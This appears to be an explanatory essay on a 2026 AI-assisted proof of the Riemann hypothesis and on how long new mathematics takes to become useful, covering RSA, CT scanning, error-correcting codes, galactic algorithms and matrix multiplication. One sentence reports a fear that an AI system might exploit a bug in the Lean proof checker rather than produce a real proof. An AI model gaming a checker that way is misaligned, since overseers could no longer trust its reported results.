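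The proof extends to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, 17. It therefore establishes one form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which many conditional theorems assume. Hundreds of results had assumed the original hypothesis, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Robin's inequality, for example, now holds unconditionally: for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n).

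Other theorems remain conditional because they assume more than Alpöge proved. In 1967 Christopher Hooley used the generalized hypothesis to show that for infinitely many primes p, the decimals of 1/p repeat only after p − 1 digits, as those of 1/7 do after six. Hooley's proof relies on the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Alpöge expects to extend his own proof.

### Why it gives no factoring method

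RSA's security depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. A code breaker with a factoring method that worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true could have used it without waiting for a proof, because multiplying the two factors would show whether the answer was right.

Proving the hypothesis also doesn't provide a way to factor a particular number, because the hypothesis describes how primes are distributed overall, as Antipov explains in *ИИ доказал гипотезу Римана, но взломать RSA не смог. Объясняем почему* (2026). For example, 3,233 is 53 × 61. One factor must be below its square root, about 57, and there are 16 primes in that range, but knowing that count does not help identify 53. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. Rumors of a separate factoring breakthrough circulated that month, but by November 29 no AI company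 had published a factoring algorithm, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026).

The generalized Riemann hypothesis applies directly to software that tests whether a number is prime. Miller's test checks a number n against a series of smaller numbers, called bases, to find one that shows n is composite. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* by plusbeauxjours notes that if the generalized hypothesis holds, the test is always right, provided that it tries every base up to 2(ln n)². For a 1,024-bit number, that is about a million bases. Key generators usually try a few dozen random bases instead, and with 40 of them, a composite number passes less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a fast test that is always right whether or not the hypothesis holds. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore give programmers no reason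 to change the tests they use every day.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

In the first days after the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. News reports gave its length in prose as 250,000 pages, and Forshaw repeated the figure in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). According to Antipov, Alpöge had already said the number was a joke.

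The Lean version soon became much shorter. Volunteers tried deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8% of it, and their version did not compile, as Jay reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026). The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the theory it needed. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer can check it in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine.

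A short proof can still be hard to understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the language of classical number theory, written with three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Lean has checked the corresponding steps, but a person cannot yet follow them from beginning to end. By contrast, number theorists worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, partly because it combines ideas they already knew.

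Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, arguing that a proof used to come with understanding but no longer has to, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. That seems right if the goal is only to establish that the theorem is true. But until somebody explains the proof, anyone who wants to adapt its method must rely on the best AI systems, which belong to a few companies.

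### Effects on mathematicians

So far AI mathematics has affected mathematicians more than anyone else. They have made their careers by proving theorems, but Yates points out that if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs, producing new mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Persiflage agrees with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who wants to prove theorems for personal glory is in the wrong place or time, but thinks that those who want to understand mathematics have much to look forward to.

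Mathematicians also have to fix problems in the papers that AI produces. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, accuses OpenAI of spreading 372 results over 719 documents with poor attribution and some serious errors. Volunteers have begun rewriting the papers, in a project that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues announced in *oai-math-revised* (2026). This work takes skill, but universities have traditionally rewarded new theorems instead. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that a good explanation of why a result is true should earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received.

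Institutions are adapting slowly. The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge's proof can win its $1 million prize. The prize rules, which predate AI mathematics, require publication in a refereed outlet and a wait of at least two years. No refereed outlet has yet published the proof.

### How long to wait, and what to look for

In early December 2026, the Riemann proof was two weeks old, and the year's other results discussed here had all been public for less than a year. Useful theorems have often had no application for decades. The lack of practical uses so far is therefore weak evidence that surprising results, such as the unit distance arrangements, will stay unused, because nobody could have built on them before 2026.

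It is much stronger evidence about the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, and anyone could have designed a product on the assumption that it was true. Yet in more than a century, no important technology was held up for lack of a proof. Any large practical effect is more likely to come from the new methods, which have had little time to produce one. Predictions about timing deserve little trust in either direction. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

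Early signs of practical use would appear outside mathematics journals. Programmers might add an algorithm based on one of these proofs to a widely used library and report that it runs faster on real inputs. A standards body might change a recommended key size and cite the theorem. An engineering firm might pay to have a method adapted to its problem. Small changes in mathematical software, such as removing "assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis" from a program's output, would show that somebody is using the theorem but not that it has made anything new possible.

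AI mathematics has already led to one piece of software, a verified proof checker, though it did not come from any theorem on this list. Breitner wrote it when some people feared that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof. The checker can also check formal proofs about software.

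## Estimating the delay between a theorem and its use

The AI proofs of 2026 are too recent to show how long new mathematics takes to become useful, but older mathematics offers many examples. The lag is the time between a result's publication and its first significant practical use. The first six rows of the table are slow cases, most of them famous, and the last three are faster.

| Mathematics | Use | Lag | What was missing |
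|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonius on conic sections, about 200 BC | Kepler's elliptical orbits, 1609 | about 1,800 years | precise records of planetary positions |
| Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | RSA encryption, 1977 | 214 years | computer networks with secrets to protect |
| Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, 1854 | general relativity, 1915; satellite navigation, from 1978 | 61 years; 124 years | a physical theory, then satellites and atomic clocks |
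| Boole's algebra of logic, 1854 | Shannon's method for designing switching circuits, 1937 | 83 years | complicated circuits, and somebody who knew both subjects |
| Radon's reconstruction formula, 1917 | CT scanning, 1971 | 54 years | computers, and contact between mathematics and medicine |
| Gallager's error-correcting codes, 1960 | a satellite television standard, 2003 | 43 years | fast chips, and engineers who remembered the codes |
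| Kalman's filter for noisy measurements, 1960 | Apollo navigation to the Moon, 1968 | 8 years | the spacecraft |
| Black and Scholes's formula for pricing options, 1973 | traders on the new Chicago options exchange, by about 1975 | about 2 years | very little |
| Compressed sensing, 2004–2006 | commercial MRI scanners, 2017 | 11 to 13 years | fast software, clinical trials and regulators' approval |

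These figures depend on the starting date and on what counts as a use. Kepler's orbits and general relativity were scientific uses, and practical benefits came later. The usual derivation of the Black–Scholes formula relies on a calculus for random processes that Kiyosi Itô published in 1944. Starting from that date gives a lag of about 30 years instead of two.

A long lag also doesn't prove that the use depended on the theorem. General and special relativity together predict that a navigation satellite's clock gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 kilometers in 38 microseconds, so the system has to correct for the drift. But engineers measured nearly the predicted drift on a test satellite in 1977 and could have corrected it without knowing the cause.

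### Five causes of delay

A result can go unused because nobody needs it yet, because the hardware or data it requires doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows both the mathematics and the problem, or because people are slow to adopt a method that already works.

Greek geometers had described the ellipse thoroughly, but Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's observations to apply it to planetary orbits, because only they were accurate enough to rule out the alternatives. He gave up an earlier theory of Mars because it disagreed with them by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Applying Boole's logic to circuits, by contrast, required a person who knew both. Claude Shannon had studied the logic at university and then worked on a machine full of electrical relays.

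RSA was delayed mainly by the lack of a need for it. Euler's theorem implies, for example, that if a number shares no factor with 33, its 20th power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. So a sender can encrypt the number 4 by cubing it to get 64 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power and takes the remainder again, which is 4 because 3 × 7 is one more than 20. To find the 7, an eavesdropper would have to factor 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy here but extremely hard for a 600-digit number. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the scheme within months of Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper calling for one, though a British government mathematician had found it in secret in 1973. The mathematics took less than one of the 214 years, but ordinary people began using RSA in large numbers only with the web browsers of the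 mid-1990s.

The waits for different prerequisites overlap, so their lengths don't add up to the total delay. In 1800, RSA would have had no computer to run on and no network to protect, and supplying only one of these would not have brought it into use any sooner. Better mathematics shortens the delay only when everything else needed is already in place.

### CT scanning

An X-ray beam weakens as it crosses the body, and the loss reveals the total density along its path. In 1917 Johann Radon proved that the totals along all lines through a slice determine the density at every point, and gave a formula for calculating it.

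A slice of four squares shows why the scanner needs many angles. Suppose beams along the two rows give totals of 3 and 7, and beams down the two columns give 4 and 6. The top row could be 1 and 2 with 3 and 4 below, or 0 and 3 with 4 and 3 below. A beam along the diagonal from top left to bottom right distinguishes the two cases, because its total is 5 in the first and 3 in the second.

Radon published in German, in the proceedings of an academy in Leipzig, with no medical use in mind. In 1956 the physicist Allan Cormack met the same problem while working part-time at a hospital in Cape Town. He found no solution in the literature, so he worked out his own and published it in 1963 and 1964, to almost no response. He learned of Radon's paper only around 1970. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, began work on a scanner in 1967 without knowing of either man's work. His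 first laboratory scan took nine days, and a large computer then took two and a half hours to solve about 28,000 equations. Doctors in London scanned the first patient in October 1971.

A machine mathematician could have removed the years between Cormack's question and his published answer by finding Radon's paper or deriving the formula again in an afternoon. It could also have told Hounsfield about Radon's and Cormack's work. But no hospital in 1930 had access to a machine that could solve 28,000 equations. If suitable computers arrived around 1960 and a company had been willing to build the scanner then, the mathematician could have brought it forward by about ten years out of 54. The gain could perhaps have been a little larger if it had found a method that needed less computing.

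### Gallager's codes

Radio noise corrupts messages, so senders add extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. In 1948 Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, but the proof gave no practical way to reach it. Robert Gallager proposed a practical method in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. His codes use many simple rules, each covering only a few bits.

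Suppose the sender transmits five bits under two rules. Bits 1, 2 and 4 must contain an even number of ones, and so must bits 2, 3 and 5. The receiver gets 1 ? ? 0 1, with two bits lost. The first rule covers only one of the lost bits, bit 2, which must be 1. The second rule covers both, so it can be used only once bit 2 is known, and it then gives 0 for bit 3. Gallager's decoder works in a similar way but exchanges probabilities, applying the rules repeatedly until the bits settle. The satellite television standard of 2003 applies this to blocks of up to 64,800 bits.

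Computers in the 1960s were too slow to do this for blocks long enough to be worthwhile. Engineers chose codes that were easier to build, and most of them forgot Gallager's. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues came close to Shannon's limit with turbo codes, which also rely on repeated decoding. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes soon afterward. By 2001 theorists could predict how well a code of this type would perform, and had designed one whose predicted power requirement was about 0.1% above the theoretical minimum.

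A machine could have saved more time here than with the scanner. The theory of 2001 needed no new equipment, and researchers can test a code by simulation. If chips were fast enough by the late 1980s, a systematic search of old papers might have saved ten years or more. It would not have removed the wait for chips or the years of negotiation over standards. Standards are necessary because a satellite and a television must use the same code.

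Faster mathematics would have saved little time even in some cases where theory reached use quickly. Compressed sensing lets an MRI scanner take fewer measurements by looking for the simplest image that fits them. Commercial scanners using it arrived 13 years after the first results, and the basic theory took about two of those years. By the bottleneck formula, instant mathematics would have shortened the delay to about 11 years.

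### Tracing papers to patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the connection between research and invention more systematically in "The Dual Frontier" (*Science*, 2017), using citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. A paper is at distance 1 if a patent cites it directly, at distance 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on. If a patent for a scanner cites an engineering paper, which cites a statistics paper, which cites a theorem, the theorem is at distance 3 unless a shorter chain exists.

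Among papers with at least one citation, 80% linked forward to a patent through citations, and 61% of patents linked back to a paper. Most linked papers were two to four citation steps from a patent. Mathematics was the most distant field, at about five steps on average.

A chain of five citations from a theorem to a patent is weak evidence that the theorem was used. If every paper received ten citations, four steps could lead to as many as 10,000 later papers, and a patent citing any of them would complete the chain, even if none of the later researchers relied on the theorem.

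Citations also miss some uses. Patent applicants cite earlier work mainly to mark the legal limits of an invention, and an engineer who learned Euler's theorem from a textbook has no reason to cite Euler. Traders and codebreakers may keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. The distances are more useful for comparing fields than for estimating a lag in years. They suggest that mathematics usually reaches technology through other sciences, so a delay in any of those sciences can delay its use.

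### Hardy's failed forecast

In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy published *A Mathematician's Apology*, which defends pure mathematics as an art. He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and thought it "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". He considered quantum mechanics just as useless. He accepted that ballistics and aerodynamics were useful in war, but found them ugly and dull and denied that they were "real" mathematics.

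In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy described quantum mechanics and number theory as almost useless. Five years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs, after physicists had used quantum mechanics to understand the nucleus. RSA, an encryption method based on number theory, was published 37 years after the book. Hardy also claimed that real mathematics had no effect on war, but Polish codebreakers had secretly used the theory of permutations against Germany's Enigma machine in 1932.

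The mathematics magazine *Plus* concludes that events proved Hardy "very wrong" about number theory. Alan Cain is more lenient in his notes to Hardy and Cain's *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (2019). He points out that Hardy never claimed that beautiful mathematics must be useless, so Hardy's only mistakes about war were misjudging how likely applications were and how soon they would come. That is a fair reading of Hardy's philosophy, but people mainly want a forecast to get likelihood and timing right.

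Hardy defined useful knowledge as knowledge likely to add to people's comfort now or fairly soon. This definition made it easy to move from "nobody uses number theory" to "nobody will". He was an expert in number theory and could judge what it contained, but its use came from computer networks, which he knew nothing about.

### Whether past lags predict future ones

Nobody compiles a table of theorems that never found a use. Suppose that of 1,000 theorems published in 1900, only 20 ever found a use, after an average of 60 years. A list of these successes would show an average lag of 60 years. A reader might then expect any new theorem to be useful in 60 years, even though the chance that it is ever useful is 2%.

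Such lists also distort estimates of the lag. Writers like surprising stories, so they choose Riemann over some engineer's formula that was used the next year, which makes lags look longer. But a theorem from 2005 that people use in 2026 cannot have a lag of more than 21 years, so recent successes would look fast even if the typical lag had not changed.

A better reason to expect shorter lags is that a machine can start from a goal. Euler and Riemann were not looking for applications, whereas Black and Scholes wanted to price options and Kalman wanted to estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements. Emmanuel Candès, one of the founders of compressed sensing, came across the effect behind it while trying to improve a medical test image. People who start from a practical problem already have a use for the result, and often the data too. A machine could start from thousands of such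 problems at once, identifying a theorem that would help with each, searching the literature for it and trying to prove it if nobody had.

Finding existing theorems that are useful may be worth as much as proving new ones. Mathematicians have published far more theorems than any engineer can read, and some could be useful today. In 2022, for instance, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a 1997 theorem to break SIKE, a proposed encryption scheme. Some delays occur because few people know both of the fields involved, and a machine with expertise in every field would largely remove those delays.

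A superhuman prover would still need a goal that somebody can state precisely. Nobody in 1763 could have asked for a way to secure web payments. The historical lags are therefore a poor guide to directed research on existing problems. They are a better guide to results like the Riemann hypothesis, which people want to prove for its own sake.

### The diffusion argument

Even after someone finds a use for a theorem, others have to adopt it. Adoption is central to the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society slowly, because its effects come from deployment rather than the invention of new capabilities.

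One framework divides the path from capability to widespread use into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, early users learn what it is good for, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. An O'Reilly article illustrates the last and slowest stage with the electrification of factories. Early attempts brought little benefit because owners only replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The larger gains came about 40 years after the first power stations of the 1880s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

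In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that better AI does not remove these barriers. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the delay is widely known to be expensive. They also note that hardly anyone used "thinking" models until almost a year after their release, when ChatGPT began switching to them automatically. If they are right, neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing product is a reason to change how soon we expect effects.

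The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the essay gives too little attention to self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement cannot overcome limits outside the AI system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That objection is logically sound, since a process can start slowly and then accelerate. But it leaves open which barriers would fall, and proving harder theorems would not by itself shorten a clinical trial.

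Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work, a point that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Formal proof is among the easiest tasks to measure, so progress there could be much faster than progress in the jobs that turn mathematics into products.

The diffusion argument is much weaker when one party can use a result without anyone else adopting it. A hospital needs approval, trained staff and a budget before a better scanning method helps its patients, but a codebreaker needs only a working program and some intercepted messages. Slow diffusion even helps the attacker, because the owners of vulnerable equipment take years to replace it. So the argument applies more to benefits open to everyone than to an exclusive advantage.

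### More ideas than laboratories can test

Some early evidence from science suggests that when thinking gets faster, the delay moves to testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, records of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), which also notes that all 637 respondents were in the United States or Britain.

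Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists also spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. The estimate of time saved deserves some caution because Google, which sells AI, led the survey, and because scientists are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The reported growth in the backlog is more credible, since a seller of AI has little reason to exaggerate it.

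The survey covers AI assistance in general, not theorem proving, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one is right. If a machine supplies 100 hypotheses a month of the same quality, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, and its backlog grows by 90 each month. If better theory helps it choose hypotheses so that two of the ten are right, it makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment. Codreanu and colleagues found some movement toward safer questions, which might raise the success rate but make each discovery less valuable.

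## Checking whether a faster algorithm is faster in practice

Anyone with a program that implements a new algorithm can time it against the old one the same day, without a laboratory or clinical trial, so it can be put to use sooner than most mathematics. But the theorem behind it usually establishes only an asymptotic improvement, and users want to know how long it takes on their own inputs.

### Crossover sizes

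Suppose that on an input of size n, method A takes 2^(0.3n) steps and method B takes 2^((log₂ n)⁴). B's number of steps grows more slowly, so B is faster in theory. The crossover size is the input size above which B takes fewer steps than A.

| Input size n | Steps for A | Steps for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^30 | 2^1,948 |
| 500 | 2^150 | 2^6,462 |
| 10,000 | 2^3,000 | 2^31,175 |
| 400,000 | 2^120,000 | 2^119,937 |

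B becomes faster than A only near n = 400,000. Even at n = 300, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40 years to run A, so B is never faster on an input that anybody could process in practice.

A follow-up paper could change this by reducing the 4 in B's exponent to 2, which would lower the crossover to n = 192. At n = 500, B would then take 18 days on the same machine, while A would still take more than 10¹⁹ years. So one good idea may be enough to make a useless algorithm useful, and a superhuman prover could start looking for that idea on the day the first version appeared.

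The name "galactic" for methods like B comes from *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who credited the term to Ken Regan.

Multiplying whole numbers is an extreme case. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to about n × log n × log log n and conjectured that the best possible rate was n × log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that rate in 2019, but their proof applies to numbers of at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, where the exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸. The factor they removed, log log n, is only about 5 for a number with a billion digits. Software libraries use the school method for short numbers and Schönhage and Strassen's method only beyond some tens of thousands of digits, whereas an RSA key has under 2,000. If the conjecture is right, AI cannot improve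 the growth rate. It could still reduce the constant factors, and Harvey and van der Hoeven hope that refinements will make their method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AI made much more difference to the theory of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying them takes up most of the running time of many neural networks. The standard method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps, because each of the n² entries in the answer takes n multiplications.

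In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If the top row of the first matrix is a, b and the right column of the second is f, h, the top right entry of the product is af + bh. Strassen computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h, which still takes two multiplications, but (a + b)h is reused in another entry, and sharing of this kind saves one multiplication overall. The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats each time the blocks are divided, and the number of operations for n-by-n matrices grows with exponent log₂ 7, or about 2.81, instead of 3.

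Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved an upper bound of 2.376 on the matrix multiplication exponent in 1990, and over the next 35 years others lowered it only to 2.371339. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They thought that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas. OpenAI found such ideas within weeks, proving a bound of 2.258 on September 24 and 9/4 (2.25) on October 2. On November 24 it proved that no method can do better.

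The table shows what each exponent would mean for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices if the number of steps were exactly n to that power.

| Method | Exponent | Steps at n = 10,000 | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 1,000 billion | nearly everywhere |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion | occasional |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 3.2 billion | none |
| AlphaEvolve, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion | none |
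| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | none |

An algorithm's actual step count includes a constant factor. A method that takes C × n^(9/4) steps takes fewer than n³ only when n is greater than C^(4/3). If C is a million, n must exceed 100 million, and storing one matrix with that many rows and columns at eight bytes per entry would take 80 petabytes.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explains that OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 bound showed that suitable algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass then constructed one. Its basic step computes c + 2 polynomial products with c multiplications, but makes the polynomials slightly longer. The exponent is about 2.56 for c = 4, 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass calls the algorithm galactic. A rough calculation from the paper's formulas suggests that it would beat the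 standard method only on matrices with more than 10⁶⁰ rows, which would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the bound to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also found that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ steps, about as many as writing down the answer. These are large advances in theory, but none of them changes practical computing, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

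The libraries that run neural networks mostly use the standard method of multiplying matrices, and their speed comes from fitting it closely to the hardware. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a blog post, describes a test in which three simple loops in Python took over two minutes to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The NumPy library took 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster. At that size, Strassen's method could save at most about three quarters of the multiplications.

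Engineers can still gain something from the simplest of the fast methods. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that picks a Strassen-type scheme for each matrix shape, or the standard method if no scheme would help. The schemes divide each matrix into a grid of two to five blocks a side, and Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor discovered some of them. On five kinds of processor, the software ran between 7.5% and 17.9% faster on average than the best standard libraries. So after more than fifty years of theory, the methods that are useful in practice are close to Strassen's original one. AI contributed by finding small schemes, which matter more here than the record exponents.

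### Where theory paid

The fast Fourier transform is the best-known success. A Fourier transform converts a recording of n samples into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing each frequency directly takes a sum over all n samples, so the whole transform takes n² steps. James Cooley and John Tukey published a faster method in 1965. It transforms the odd-numbered and even-numbered samples separately, then combines the results with a few operations per sample. It splits each half again in the same way, so it needs only log₂ n rounds. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The number of operations per sample in each round is so small that the method is faster even for short inputs. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used the same idea around 1805 to calculate orbits by hand.

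Linear programming finds the best plan under limits that are all simple sums, such as the cheapest mix of crude oils that meets a refinery's requirements. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and if a best plan exists, one of the corners is a best plan. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built examples with n variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners. That made it a bad algorithm by the usual theoretical standard, but it was fast on real problems, and solvers still use it.

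In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, never needs exponential time. It encloses the solution in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and shrinks the ellipsoid step by step. With 1,000 variables, the theory guarantees only that each step reduces the volume by about 0.05%, and in practice the simplex method was much faster. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method, which cuts through the middle of the solid. It also never needs exponential time, and it works well in practice, usually taking only a few dozen steps even on large problems.

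Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers, estimated that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster, while better computers contributed a factor of about 1,600. Thorsten Koch and colleagues found a factor of nine from algorithms between 2001 and 2020, and 20 from hardware. For harder problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the algorithmic factor was about 50. These figures come from timing real software, so they include the constant factors that theory leaves out, but they don't show how much of the gain came from theorems. Much of it came from engineering, such as simplifying a problem before solving it and handling mostly empty matrices efficiently.

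Other impractical first versions have led to practical ones. In 2009, Craig Gentry showed how to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a 2011 implementation, a cleanup step that the computer must repeat throughout the calculation took up to half an hour. By 2016, cryptographers had a version that took under a tenth of a second. Gallager's error-correcting codes became practical mainly because chips improved. Lipton also argues in his post that galactic algorithms can lead to new methods and sometimes become practical.

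### How often algorithms improve

Famous cases cannot show how often a better algorithm makes a large difference. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, surveyed 113 algorithm families, each containing the algorithms for one problem. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, apparently an earlier version of the study, counts 25 algorithms in the sorting family alone. For each family, Sherry and Thompson compared how much the algorithms improved with how much processors improved over the same decades.

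About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, and 14% improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families improved at least as much as hardware did. The Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* lists the search for the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum as one of the fastest-improving. The obvious method takes about n³ steps and the best takes about n. At a billion steps a second, searching a million numbers would take about 32 years with the obvious method and about a thousandth of a second with the best one.

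In MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*, Thompson says that algorithms matter substantially more than hardware once a problem has billions or trillions of data points. This is because the gap between two growth rates widens as the input grows, but the advantage helps only people with that much data. The study behind the article also compares theoretical step counts, so it can count a galactic algorithm as progress. On the other hand, it leaves out approximate methods, which are often good enough for an engineer. Its most useful finding for judging a superhuman prover is probably how much improvement varies among algorithm families. In many of the families that have not improved, the old algorithm may already be close to the best possible, leaving little for a better mathematician to find.

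### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to improve programs, avoids the crossover problem when its users score programs by measured running time on real inputs. Users supply a working program, and in each round the model receives some of the best earlier versions with their scores, then proposes changes to the code. Because the measured time includes the effects of constant factors and memory delays, a galactic algorithm, which is faster only on impractically large inputs, cannot get the best score.

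Google DeepMind reported the first results in May 2025. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The rule reduces waste on machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have idle processors. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel, a small program at the core of training Google's Gemini models, by 23%.

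Its best-known mathematical result was a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, but it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so nobody can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger ones. The new scheme saves about 2% of the multiplications each time it replaces two levels of Strassen's. The scheduling rule is less well known but was worth far more to Google.

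The 2026 work on the exponent shows how people and the loop divide the labor. Dupont and colleagues first rewrote an existing optimization problem to run on graphics processors, which let them handle about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. That change produced about 60% of their improvement. AlphaEvolve then revised the optimization program. Each version started from the previous version's best solution, ran for about five hours on one processor, and returned a bound on the exponent. Finally, the researchers checked the winning bound in exact arithmetic. The loop scored each version only on the exponent, so it did not select for algorithms that anyone could run.

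### Steps for judging a new algorithm

Somebody deciding whether a newly announced algorithm matters can check six things.

1. Constants. Ask for a working program and the size at which it overtakes the current method. Counts of operations make this size look too small. By that measure, one level of Strassen's method wins on any matrix larger than 15 by 15, but in practice the crossover is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

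2. Input sizes in use. Compare the crossover with the inputs people have now and expect to have soon. A faster way to multiply million-digit numbers does nothing for RSA.

3. Memory. Processors often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. One of Zhu and colleagues' schedules kept more of a graphics chip busy but fetched data from scattered places. The extra memory traffic pushed the chip to its power limit, its clock slowed from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz, and the whole job took longer.

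4. Parallelism. A method with more steps can win if many processors can share them. PDLP, a linear programming method that Google researchers published in 2021, needs far more steps than an interior-point method. But each step is simple enough to spread across a graphics processor, and on some very large problems PDLP finishes first.

5. Accuracy. Computers round numbers, and Strassen-type methods add and subtract large intermediate results. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 1.23 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then gives 0 instead of 1.23. Zhu and colleagues cut the error by about 17% compared with AlphaTensor's software by keeping intermediate results at higher precision.

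6. Share of the total cost. Google's 23% faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the time. Matrix multiplication takes up much more of the work when a language model reads a prompt. Zhu and colleagues' software made that stage, and the equivalent stage in a video model, between 11% and 18% faster on average.

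## Identifying limits that no theorem removes

For some problems no fast algorithm exists, and a better mathematician can at most prove that none exists. A proved limit is permanent, but a conjectured one, such as the belief that P differs from NP, could still be refuted. AI systems refuted two well-known conjectures of this kind in October 2026. Mathematics can describe physical limits, such as the error in every measurement, but cannot remove them.

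### Proved limits

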